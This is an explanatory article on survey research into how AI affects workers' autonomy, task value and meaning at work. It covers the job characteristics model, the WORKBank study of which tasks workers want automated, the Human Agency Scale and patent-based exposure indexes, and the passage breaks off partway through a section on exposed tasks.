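# How AI affects the value, autonomy and meaning workers find in their tasks, according to surveys

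## What surveys measure when they ask about value, autonomy and meaning at work

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work in many jobs, such as drafting documents and writing software. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) observe in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* that research on automation has mostly dealt with employment and income. But a job also gives people some say in how they spend the day, and can give them a sense that their effort serves a purpose. Researchers study how AI affects this side of work by surveying workers or by running survey experiments, in which people judge randomly varied situations.

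Survey answers depend heavily on the question. For example, a researcher could ask an analyst who drafts a monthly report for her department whether she wants AI to write the draft. She may prefer to write it herself, because writing is how she finds out what the figures mean. The researcher could instead ask an engineer whether AI is able to write the draft, and the engineer may reply that a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, handles such reports easily. Or the researcher could wait until the analyst has used a drafting tool for six months and ask whether her job feels different. She may mind the change more or less than she expected.

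### Wanting AI, being exposed to it and using it

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked American workers to suppose that an AI system could do a task completely, and then "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The answer, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), is the worker's automation desire. The supposition is meant to keep doubts about the AI's competence out of the answer, though nobody can be sure that respondents put those doubts aside. Shao and colleagues had a separate panel of 52 AI experts judge competence, and asked both groups to rate how much human involvement each task needs on a five-step Human Agency Scale.

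AI exposure is a researcher's estimate of how far AI could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it there. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, count a task as exposed if it falls in the top quarter of an index that matches AI patents to tasks. Other researchers call a task exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Ranjit and colleagues cite an estimate, using that second definition, that language models alone are relevant to most of the tasks in 1.8% of US occupations, but that the share rises to more than 46% when the models are combined with ordinary productivity software. Exposure covers both automation, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement, and augmentation, where AI helps a person who keeps the main responsibility.

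Both teams took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Ranjit and colleagues report that it covers 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks. A typical task, listed for credit analysts, is studying financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. Using the same list makes studies easier to compare, but the descriptions are somewhat vague, so two analysts may do quite different things under the same description.

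AI use is a worker's own report of using AI on the job. It may not match workers' desire for automation. Shao and colleagues compared their ratings of automation desire with records of use of Claude.ai, a chatbot, from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations with the highest average desire accounted for 1.26% of the recorded use. The figure doesn't explain the gap, because small occupations would produce little traffic even if their members were keen to use AI. Workers can also be exposed to a technology without using it. In their study of robots, Nikolova and colleagues matched workers' answers to the number of robots per 10,000 workers in their industry, so a payroll clerk at a carmaker counts as exposed along with the welders. Exposure doesn't reveal desire either. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper on working conditions and exposure estimates, notes that a worker may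 wish to keep a highly exposed activity.

### The job characteristics model

Whether AI has changed how work feels is the hardest of these matters to measure, because surveys have to turn feelings into something people can rate. Much of the vocabulary they use comes from the job characteristics model. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) set out this model, which traces motivation to five features of a job.

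| Feature of the job | What a high rating means | State it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job calls on a range of activities and talents | Experienced meaningfulness |
| Task identity | The worker carries a whole piece of work through to a visible result | Experienced meaningfulness |
| Task significance | The work affects the lives or work of other people | Experienced meaningfulness |
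| Autonomy | The worker decides when and how to do the work | Experienced responsibility |
| Feedback | Doing the work shows the worker how well it went | Knowledge of results |

Hackman and Oldham use the three states in the right-hand column to explain motivation. They argue that people feel good when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about, and that this feeling rewards the effort and prompts more of it. If any of the three states is missing, the cycle should stall. For example, someone who is responsible for an important task but never learns how it turned out has little to feel good about. When all three are present, Hackman and Oldham expect strong internal motivation, good performance, high satisfaction, and low absence and turnover. To illustrate task significance, they compare workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes with workers who fill boxes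 with paper clips. The skill required may be much the same, but the brake workers are far more likely to find their work meaningful.

An AI drafting tool could affect everything listed in the table. The analyst no longer produces the report from start to finish herself, which lowers task identity. If the tool sets the structure, she loses autonomy. Feedback could improve because the tool may point out her errors as she works, but it could also worsen because she learns little about her own performance from praise for a report that AI mostly wrote.

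Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organizations. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, experienced meaningfulness correlated at 0.64 with internal motivation but only 0.13 with supervisors' ratings of how well people worked. Hackman and Oldham acknowledged that part of this difference may arise because employees rated their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, which tends to raise the correlation between the two. Surveys that ask about AI use and job feelings in one sitting could inflate correlations in the same way.

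People also differed in how much these job features mattered to them. Hackman and Oldham measured growth need strength, which is how much a person wants challenge and development from work. Autonomy correlated with feeling responsible for results at 0.59 among people in the top quarter on this measure, but at only 0.11 among those in the bottom quarter. If that holds for AI, the same loss of autonomy could hurt one worker and barely affect another, and an average across both would hide the difference.

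### A score for the whole job

Hackman and Oldham combined the five ratings into one number, the motivating potential score:

**Motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback**

*The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), a study of AI in team meetings, gives the divisor as 2. The original formula uses 3, which also fits the averages the study reports. With each feature rated from 1 to 7, the score ranges from 1 to 343.

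Suppose the analyst rates skill variety, task identity and task significance at 4 each, autonomy at 5 and feedback at 4. Her job scores 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. If a drafting tool then lowers her autonomy to 3 and changes nothing else, the score drops to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48. If task identity had fallen by the same two points, the score would have dropped to about 67, because the formula averages task identity with skill variety and task significance before multiplying by autonomy and feedback. A gain in one rating can also offset a loss in another. If autonomy falls from 5 to 4 while the tool's comments raise feedback from 4 to 5, the score stays at 80.

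The fall from 80 to 48 does not show a 40% loss of motivation, because the evidence does not support multiplying the ratings. Hackman and Oldham themselves compared the score with a plain sum of the five ratings. The score correlated at 0.46 with internal motivation and 0.49 with general satisfaction, and the sum correlated at 0.51 and 0.52. They judged the differences too small to matter, but noted that multiplying can compound the errors in each rating.

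Later tests mostly went against the formula. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies of the model. According to *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001), it found that a plain sum of the scores predicted work outcomes better than the formula did. Boonzaier and colleagues also found an exception in a study of 94 nursing employees, where Ferris and Gilmore were more likely to detect differences between kinds of people when they multiplied the scores. Evans and Ondrack then repeated the test with 1,193 blue-collar men in Ontario and favored adding. With a plain sum, the analyst's job falls from 21 to 19 out of a possible 35, a much smaller drop than the formula gives.

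Boonzaier and colleagues concluded that research had also failed to confirm the three psychological states as the link between job features and outcomes. In the 1976 data, feeling responsible for results was already related about equally to all five features, although the theory tied it to autonomy alone. There is still good evidence that people whose jobs rate high on the five features are more motivated and more satisfied. This makes the features sensible to ask about in surveys on AI, but it is not enough to predict how far motivation will fall when the rating for one of them falls.

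The worked example is also artificial because it changes only autonomy. Ghosh and colleagues showed people videos of a team meeting with an AI system in the room and had 25 of them answer as the team lead, on scales from 1 to 5. Rated autonomy was 3.71 when a highly competent system waited to be called by name and 2.44 when it spoke up unasked. Ratings of the other four features fell too, and the average motivating potential score fell from 50 to 22. A change in how AI behaves can therefore affect all five features at once, and readers of a survey that measured only autonomy would then blame lost autonomy for harm that also came from the other features.

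### Self-determination theory and the 60% figure

The job characteristics model considers other people mainly as those whom the work affects. Self-determination theory, from psychology, puts more emphasis on relationships at work. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling able to master what one does) and relatedness (caring about the people one works with and feeling that they care in return). According to the theory, only work that satisfies these needs can motivate people from within and feel meaningful to them.

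Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, studied 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, using the European Working Conditions Survey for 2005, 2010 and 2015. They defined work meaningfulness as how far people see their jobs as purposeful and worthwhile, and measured it with two statements, one that the job gives a feeling of work well done and the other that it gives a feeling of doing useful work. They measured relatedness with questions about help and support from colleagues and the boss, and autonomy with questions about such things as the freedom to change one's methods or the order of tasks.

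The paper's best-known result is that autonomy, competence and relatedness account for about 60% of the variation in work meaningfulness, but its summary doesn't mention that this is 60% of the explained variation only. All the factors in the calculation, including pay, hours, job security and occupation, together explained 20.5% of the differences between workers' answers, so the three needs accounted for roughly 12% of all the differences. The factors did not explain the other four-fifths or so, which came from personality, circumstances the survey did not cover, or ordinary noise in questionnaire answers.

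The comparison between factors is more reliable. The three needs contributed about 4.6 times as much as pay, benefits, career prospects, job insecurity and working hours combined. Income and benefits contributed less than half a percent of the explained part. Relatedness contributed most, though it is easy to overlook in a debate about AI and autonomy. An analyst who now puts her questions to a chatbot instead of talking her drafts over with a colleague may lose something that the five features in the table do not cover. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, likewise found that the social side of work explained 17% of the variance in job satisfaction beyond what features such as autonomy explain.

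None of this proves that more autonomy would make a given job more meaningful. Nikolova and Cnossen describe their results as correlations, and note that people who want meaningful work probably seek out jobs that offer it. The associations are also modest. On indexes from 0 to 100, a worker who scores ten points higher on autonomy scores 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on meaningfulness.

### Meaning and satisfaction, job and task

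Job satisfaction is broader than work meaningfulness because it also reflects pay, conditions and the worker's expectations. A nurse can find the work important but the shifts unbearable, and a well-paid employee can be content in a job that seems to serve no purpose. Among the Europeans whom Nikolova and Cnossen studied, meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions correlated at 0.33, so they overlap but are far from the same.

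The measured difference between meaning and satisfaction depends on how the questions are worded, though. Hackman and Oldham found a correlation of 0.64 between experienced meaningfulness and general satisfaction. *Outcomes of Meaningful Work* (Allan, Batz-Barbarich and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 articles covering 23,144 people and found correlations of 0.70 or more between meaningful work and attitudes such as engagement. With correlations this high, respondents may not always be distinguishing between the concepts. A finding that AI users are satisfied is therefore weak evidence about meaning, and its strength varies between questionnaires.

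Surveys can cover a whole job or individual tasks within it. Hackman and Oldham asked about whole jobs, as do most national surveys. Shao and colleagues asked about tasks, as did Ranjit and colleagues. The related paper *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) examines how pointless workers find particular tasks. Studies of tasks can measure task value (how far a worker sees the task as important, worthwhile and leading to a real result), task meaningfulness, or accomplishment (the feeling of having achieved something by doing the task oneself).

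People can find the same activity more or less meaningful depending on the circumstances. Nikolova and Cnossen cite experiments by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, including one in which people assembled Lego. Participants worked more, and for lower pay, when the experimenters acknowledged the finished product than when they destroyed it.

Task ratings alone can't show how AI affects a job as a whole. When AI takes over a chore that an analyst finds pointless, her job may mean more to her if she spends the freed time on something better, but it may not if she spends that time checking AI drafts. A study would also have to record how long each task takes and what replaces it.

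### Reading the numbers

Nearly all these studies use Likert scales, which offer ordered answers, usually five or seven, and researchers assign each answer a number. The steps between answers may not be equal. Going from "not at all" to "slightly" may be a bigger change than going from "a lot" to "entirely", yet an average treats the two as equal. The meaning of an average also depends on the labels. Shao and colleagues count an average automation desire above 3 as a positive attitude, but 3 on their scale is labelled "moderately", so workers who rate a task 2.5 on average still, to some degree, want to hand it over.

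Answers can also cluster at one end of the scale. Only about 5% of the workers in Nikolova and Cnossen's data disagreed that their work was useful or well done, and the median score for meaningfulness was about 90 out of 100. When people start that high, a survey can detect a loss of meaning far more easily than a gain.

Survey scales differ in length and wording, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of answers in a sample. In *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), 2,172 Dutch adults judged a workplace that brought in either human safety supervisors or AI monitoring. With AI monitoring alone, they rated the work 0.11 standard deviations less meaningful and 0.15 less satisfying. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.11 moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. An effect of that size is hard to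 notice in one person but could matter across a workforce.

Ghosh and colleagues recorded a fall in autonomy of more than one and a half standard deviations, about fifteen times the size of Nikolova's result. Ghosh's participants saw a polite, reactive AI and an intrusive one in quick succession, which makes any contrast stronger, whereas each of Nikolova's respondents judged a single workplace. The size of a standard deviation also depends on who is in the sample. When people give similar answers, it is smaller, so the same one-point change counts as a larger effect.

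## Which tasks 1,500 American workers want AI to do

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University ran the first large survey to ask workers task by task what they would give to AI. Between January and May 2025, they built a database called WORKBank. It holds 1,500 workers' and 52 AI experts' ratings of the same 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

The survey covers AI agents, meaning software that can plan multi-step work and carry it out using other programs. The team left out physical work because these agents have no body. A language model, GPT-4o, picked the O\*NET occupations that mainly involve computers and the tasks that a person can do on one. The team kept the tasks that people do more than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. It then recruited 1,678 people, who supplied 7,016 task ratings, and dropped every occupation with fewer than ten participants. Many of the 104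 remaining occupations have only ten to twelve participants.

Each task counts once in the headline figures, however many Americans do it. A geographer's task counts as much as an accountant's, so a share of tasks in WORKBank is not a share of workers or working hours.

### The interview and the order of the questions

Participants first answered five open questions aloud: what they do for a living, which tasks fill their time, what software they use, how they do their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they envision using AI. They could correct the transcript as they went. The team wanted people to think about their own working day before giving any numerical ratings, and used speech because it is quicker than typing.

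Next, participants answered questions about tasks from their own occupation, skipping any task they had never done. For each remaining task, they said how skilled they were at it, how much of their day it took and how close it was to their core skills. They then rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task "without thinking about salary". They rated their automation desire only after answering these questions.

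The familiarity check excludes ratings from people who have never done the task, though having done it once is enough to pass. Shao and colleagues included the other two questions so that people would consider job security and enjoyment before answering. But someone who has just imagined losing her job may answer more warily, and someone who has just said she enjoys a task may feel bound to keep it. Because everyone answered in the same order, it is impossible to tell how much these questions changed the ratings. Asking them of only a random half of the participants would have made it possible to measure their effect.

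### What workers would hand over

For 46.1% of the tasks, average desire was above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Only 7.11% of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more, and only 6.16% averaged 2 ("slightly") or less. An average near 3 could mean either that everyone chose "moderately" or that half chose "not at all" and half "entirely".

The share of tasks that workers want automated depends heavily on the threshold used. It is 7% if wanting automation means an average rating of at least "a lot", 46% if it means more than "moderately", and 94% if it means more than "slightly". It is therefore too strong to say that workers want AI to do nearly half of their tasks. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper that uses WORKBank to decide which AI test questions matter most to workers, counts only a strong desire for automation.

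The table gives some of the tasks at the two ends of the ranking.

| Occupation | Task | Average desire (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Emergency dispatchers | Maintaining files about emergency calls | 4.67 |
| Payroll clerks | Recording pay adjustments for past errors or backdated raises | 4.60 |
| Desktop publishers | Converting files for print or the internet | 4.50 |
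| Statisticians | Reporting results, including in graphs and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts | Using analytic methods to predict or control operations | 4.33 |
| Graphic designers | Creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Accountants and auditors | Preparing and checking financial records | 1.75 |
| Librarians | Classifying and cataloging materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Writing stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
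| Logistics analysts | Contacting vendors about available materials | 1.50 |
| Ticket agents | Tracing customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Most of the twenty tasks that workers most want AI to do involve keeping records, backing up files or sending routine notices. Eight of the twenty at the bottom are tasks done by editors and graphic designers, and several others involve dealing with customers, vendors or colleagues. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. One art director surveyed was willing to let AI make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation."

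But workers also want to keep some tasks that seem dull and hand over some that seem satisfying. Cataloging books looks about as repetitive as maintaining a dispatcher's files, yet librarians want to keep it. Logistics analysts would give up the analysis, which seems central to the job, and keep the phone calls. They may value the contact with vendors, or they may doubt that AI could get direct answers from them.

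### The reasons workers gave

Participants who rated their desire for automation at 3 or more could tick any of six reasons. In 69.4% of these cases, they said automation would free up time for higher-value work. They cited repetitiveness in 46.6% of cases, better quality in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%.

The leading reason, freeing time for "higher-value work", could mean work that the employer prizes, work that the worker finds more meaningful, or both. It is also an easy reason to choose, because few people would deny having more valuable work to do. And it expresses only a hope about how workers would spend the freed time; how they actually spend it is a question for later surveys. None of the six reasons was that a task seems pointless, although later research does connect pointlessness with willingness to delegate.

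Participants who rated their desire at 1 or 2 were not given such a list, so the evidence on why people don't want AI to do a task comes from the spoken interviews. When describing how they envisioned using AI, 28.0% of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings. Among these, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy or abilities, 23.0% feared for their jobs and 16.3% were concerned that AI lacks human qualities, a category that included worries about losing creative control or the power to decide. These are about 13%, 6% and 5% of all participants. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a news summary from the university's AI institute, gives the 45% without mentioning that it applies only to those who had voiced concerns. Some worried participants may not have said so, because the interviewers asked about uses of AI rather than worries.

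### Enjoyment, job worries and what AI can do

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' desire for AI to do a task with other ratings of the same tasks. They used rank correlations, which measure how similarly two ratings order the tasks. Desire correlated at −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with concern about job loss, so workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on. Desire correlated at 0.17 with the experts' ratings of what AI could do.

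With 844 tasks, correlations of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that goes along with the other, which is about 8% for enjoyment (0.28 × 0.28), 5% for job-loss concern and 3% for expert-rated capability. Many tasks must therefore not fit the pattern. A payroll clerk may want to keep doing a tedious check because she has to answer for the mistakes, and a statistician may like making charts but still want AI to make them so that they are finished sooner.

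Part of the weakness comes from noise in the ratings. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues estimate that differences between tasks account for about 5% of the variation in desire, after allowing for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other traits. Nearly all the rest lies between people rating the same task, who typically give ratings about 1.1 points away from its average. The tasks themselves typically differ by only about a quarter of a point.

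This matters because so few people rated each task. Dividing 7,016 ratings among 844 tasks would give about eight each, and some of those ratings were for occupations that the team later dropped. With eight ratings, chance typically shifts a task's average by 0.4 points, which is more than the real differences between tasks. Roughly calculated, only about 30% of the variation among the averages reflects the tasks, and the rest depends on who happened to answer.

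Noise distorts the highest and lowest scores most. WORKBank has ten tax preparers. Even if all ten rated scheduling appointments and all ten chose 5, the usual statistical correction for small samples would pull the score back to about 3.7. Tax preparers would still want to hand the task over, but the perfect score is partly luck. The librarians' attachment to cataloging may be partly luck too. Noise in workers' ratings also weakens the correlation between desire and capability. Without it, the correlation would be closer to 0.3, which would still account for only about a tenth of the variation.

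Shao and colleagues answered this concern by repeating the analysis on 238 "high-signal" tasks, where differences between tasks accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings, up from 5%. But they had picked tasks whose raters agreed with each other and whose average ratings were far from the overall average, which would raise the figure even if the ratings were largely noise.

Workers disagreed about what they wanted AI to do, even within the same occupation. In the spoken interviews, one editor was "resistant to using AI" and would check every suggestion carefully if forced to use it, while another hoped to use it more for proofreading within a couple of months. Experience plays some part. Workers with more than ten years in their occupation rated their desire for automation 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years. So a company that automated the tasks with the highest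 average ratings would still take work away from some employees who wanted to keep it.

### Four zones of desire and capability

Combining workers' desire with the experts' ratings of AI's capability sorts the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | Capability in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
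| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

Shao and colleagues recommend deploying AI in the Green Light zone and doing more research for the R&D Opportunity zone, which includes tasks such as monitoring budgets and creating production schedules, according to Stanford HAI. They urge caution in the Red Light zone, which matters most for autonomy and meaning at work because AI could take over its tasks against workers' wishes.

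The boundaries between the zones are imprecise, however. The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, well above the 46.1% that averaged more than 3, so the zones must use a looser cut-off than the headline figure. Counting tasks that average exactly 3 as high desire would probably explain the gap, because such averages are common when only a handful of people rate a task. The shares of the four zones barely changed among the 238 high-signal tasks, so the overall proportions seem fairly stable. But that doesn't make the placement of any one task reliable, which matters to an employer deciding whether to automate it.

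The capability ratings also have weaknesses. Of the 52 experts, 25 were PhD students and 15 worked in industry, and the team recruited them by word of mouth. At least two experts rated each task, and further reviews kept their scores fairly close, but agreement was still 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts knew AI but had not necessarily done the jobs whose tasks they rated, such as bookkeeping or petroleum engineering.

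Shao and colleagues also compared investment with workers' wishes. They used a language model to match AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, to the tasks. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers' desire for automation is low, and called this a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so startups spread evenly over the tasks would have produced almost the same figure. The data therefore show that investors take little notice of workers' wishes, not that they go against them. Stanford HAI wrongly presents the 41% as a share of tasks.

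### The Human Agency Scale

The Human Agency Scale has these five levels:

- **H1:** AI does the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** AI needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** AI and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

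Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 as automation and the other three levels as augmentation. They gave each task the level that most of its raters chose, and each occupation its most common level. In the workers' ratings, H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Stanford HAI incorrectly reports this figure as a share of respondents. H5 was the most common level only for editors.

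The experts leaned toward less human involvement. They put 16 occupations mainly at H1, among them computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks. The gap was two levels for 16.4% of tasks, according to Shao and colleagues' project website. Financial examiners, who check that banks follow the law, mostly chose H4 for tasks that the experts mostly put at H1.

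For the remaining 25.6% of tasks, workers chose less human involvement than the experts did. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3, while experts thought H5 was necessary. Public relations specialists and transportation planners also tended to choose a lower level than the experts did.

### Did workers say what they want or what the task needs?

Participants rated "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so the results above reflect what they thought the task required, not what they preferred. A credit analyst who thinks that AI overlooks signs of fraud might choose H4 even though she would rather be less involved. Her colleague might love the work but choose H2 because he expects AI to manage without him.

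The follow-up question has the same slant. Participants who chose H3 or higher could tick seven reasons why collaboration would be needed, such as specialist knowledge or the need to check quality. Only one of the seven, about high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control", refers to what the worker wants. Yet Shao and colleagues call the answers "worker-desired" levels. Ranjit and colleagues used nearly the same wording in their survey and also treated the answers as preferences. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* describes the WORKBank ratings as the human involvement that workers "would like to retain".

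The gap of 47.5% therefore has at least three possible causes. Workers may want to stay in charge, they may know about difficulties in their tasks that AI researchers overlook, or they may underestimate AI. If they underestimate AI, the gap should close as they get used to better systems, but if they want to stay in charge, it should persist however good the systems become. WORKBank covers a single period, so it can't separate the three explanations. A second question, asking how much of the task workers would like to do themselves if AI needed no help, would have helped considerably to distinguish them.

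Records of how people use AI offer a partial check on the survey answers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The human led and AI assisted (H4) in 72% of them, while AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. At first sight, people use AI much as workers in 2025 said they wanted to, or keep an even larger role for themselves.

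The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In the survey, H4 meant that AI could not succeed without human input, while in the study of conversations it meant that the human was leading. Someone can lead an AI that could have done the task alone. The conversations also included schoolwork and personal matters, and they came only from the ordinary chatbot, which is designed for back-and-forth exchanges. The sample left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for handing over longer pieces of work, where human involvement would probably be lower. A language model assigned the levels to a quarter of a million conversations, using instructions that the researchers had refined on only ten sample conversations per category until its labels matched their own.

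The differences between kinds of task are more informative, because all the figures come from the same method. AI worked alone or nearly alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53.3% of those about converting documents between formats. Converting files is also among the tasks that WORKBank's participants most wanted AI to do.

### Who took part and which tasks are missing

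Of the 1,678 people recruited, 1,060 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 184 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The other 434 responded to LinkedIn messages or flyers. On Prolific, the team admitted only people who used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. The participants were spread across sectors much like the American workforce but were younger.

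A sample that matches the workforce by sector may still differ from it in attitudes. People who fill in online studies in their spare time are probably more at ease with new software than others in the same job, which could raise the reported desire for automation. Shao and colleagues note that some workers may hold back honest answers because they fear for their jobs or suspect that someone is watching them. This could lower the reported desire, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

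The list of tasks has gaps too. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on TaskNet, a project whose researchers include two members of the WORKBank team. They interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed the accounts into 202 tasks, 79 of which had no counterpart in O\*NET. In a check against other workers' accounts, O\*NET covered 79% of the tasks described and TaskNet covered 89%. If other occupations are similar, WORKBank has no ratings for about a fifth of what people do at work. The missing tasks could easily include informal duties, such as calming an anxious client or helping a new colleague, which may be the best part of the job for some people.

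### What has changed since early 2025

The capability ratings have become outdated faster than any other part of WORKBank. AI now does research mathematics, but in early 2025 the experts thought that mathematicians' work mostly needed continuous human involvement, and one mathematician in the interviews called AI "useless at this moment".

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how AI is progressing on the work that people want to delegate. It turns tasks with an automation desire above 3, from 35 WORKBank occupations, into 130 tests for AI agents. In one test based on reporters' work, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, finds where pollution broke the limits and prepares material for a story. An agent earns credit for a line of reasoning only if every step is right. On the harder half of the tests, Claude Opus 4, released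 in May 2025 just as the survey was ending, scored 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% a year later, and stronger models have followed.

As AI becomes capable of more tasks, those that workers want to hand over move from the R&D Opportunity zone to the Green Light zone, and those they would rather keep move from Low Priority to Red Light. If AI became capable of all 844 tasks and nobody changed their mind, 55.8% would be in the Green Light zone and 44.2% in the Red Light zone. But workers may well change their minds. Someone who gave a low rating in 2025 because she distrusted AI might answer differently after a year of good results, while someone who enjoys the task might not.

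Only a new round of the survey could show whether that has happened, and there doesn't seem to have been one. The updates on Shao and colleagues' project website, which run to May 2026, include the data release and the use of WORKBank in JobBench, but no second round.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), the closest later survey, asked 289 American adults who had already used AI about everyday and work situations in which an AI agent could act for them. People were less willing to delegate in professional settings than in travel or communication. They were also less willing when they expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling, which fits the link between enjoyment and desire for automation in WORKBank. In their own words, many wanted AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final say. These answers are closer to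 a stated wish for control than anything the Human Agency Scale recorded. But each person judged only one work situation, drawn at random from five, so the survey can't confirm or correct WORKBank's ranking of tasks.

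## Whether AI reaches the tasks workers like or the tasks they find pointless

Whether AI takes over the drudgery at work and leaves people the interesting parts, as many often hope, depends partly on which tasks it can do and which tasks workers would be glad to lose. Two papers from 2026 examine these questions using the same survey. Ranjit and colleagues studied how workers experience the tasks that AI can do, and warned that many of these may be the enjoyable ones. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, by Ghia, Ranjit and two other researchers, reports that workers are keener to hand over a task the more pointless they find it.

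### The survey behind both papers

Ranjit and colleagues recruited 202 American workers on Prolific, accepting only people who knew at least one O\*NET task from their own occupation very well. They kept only tasks that at least three participants described as very or extremely familiar, which left 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Each worker rated up to ten tasks in random order. This produced 620 ratings, an average of about three per worker and between three and four per task. The average rating for any single task is therefore even less reliable than in WORKBank, and only patterns across many tasks deserve much weight.

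Because of the familiarity rule, participants were probably describing work they do, but the rule also excluded specialized and licensed work that few of them knew. When the team shortened its list of candidate tasks, it favored those that people do often and those with high estimated AI exposure, so the survey probably includes few tasks far beyond AI's abilities.

For each task, participants rated their agreement with 33 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the statements measure perceived value: that the task is "important to the success of my team or organization", "results in a visible or tangible outcome" and "gives me a sense of accomplishment", and that workers have "the freedom to decide how to carry out this task" and "receive useful feedback about how well this task is done".

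Ranjit and colleagues drew the statements on freedom, feedback and accomplishment from Hackman and Oldham's three psychological states. The accomplishment statement represents experienced meaningfulness, but only loosely, because a programmer can feel proud of fixing a difficult bug in a product that she thinks nobody needs.

The other 28 statements cover how pointless the task is, whether it protects the worker's status, whether it calls for human strengths such as empathy, and whether it contributes to a good life. One of them, that the task "feels meaningful and worthwhile", is closer to task meaningfulness than any of the five value items. The questionnaire also included WORKBank's questions about how much workers want a task automated and how much human involvement it needs.

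### Measuring exposure with patents

To estimate whether AI could do the tasks, Ranjit and colleagues used an index rather than survey respondents' judgments. The index, from Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia's *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations* (2024), compares O\*NET tasks with 24,758 AI patents from 2015 to 2022. A language-processing model turns each task description, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the closest match. A task's score is its highest similarity to any one patent.

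Many of the matches between tasks and patents make sense. Capturing moving magnetic resonance images, a task for imaging technologists, scored 0.86 against a patent for detecting patients' movements with a neural network. Others look like accidents of wording. For entering new specifications into the programs of computer-controlled machine tools, a task for the machines' operators, the closest patent was for recording changes to a computer network in a blockchain ledger, with a score of 0.84.

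Even a good match shows only that someone sought a patent for something similar, and the invention may never have worked or reached the market. The patent data also end in 2022, before language models came into wide use at work. Septiandri and colleagues list proofreaders among the 20 occupations that AI affects least, along with pile driver operators and butchers, but the experts in WORKBank thought AI could do most of proofreaders' tasks alone. The index therefore probably misses much of the office work that current AI does well.

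The score above which a task counts as affected also matters. Septiandri and colleagues set this cut-off at the 90th percentile, and *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) later did the same. Ranjit and colleagues used the 75th percentile, which gives them more exposed tasks to study but also includes weaker matches. The data source can even change the conclusion. *Follow the money*, which measures exposure through the products of AI startups, concludes that automation will reach routine tasks first and largely spare expert roles in the short term.

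### What sets exposed tasks apart

Ranjit and colleagues then tested, for each of the 33 statements, whether exposed tasks receive different ratings from less exposed ones. Put simply, their regression has this form:

**Rating of a task = baseline + gap (if the task is exposed) + sector difference + occupation difference + noise**

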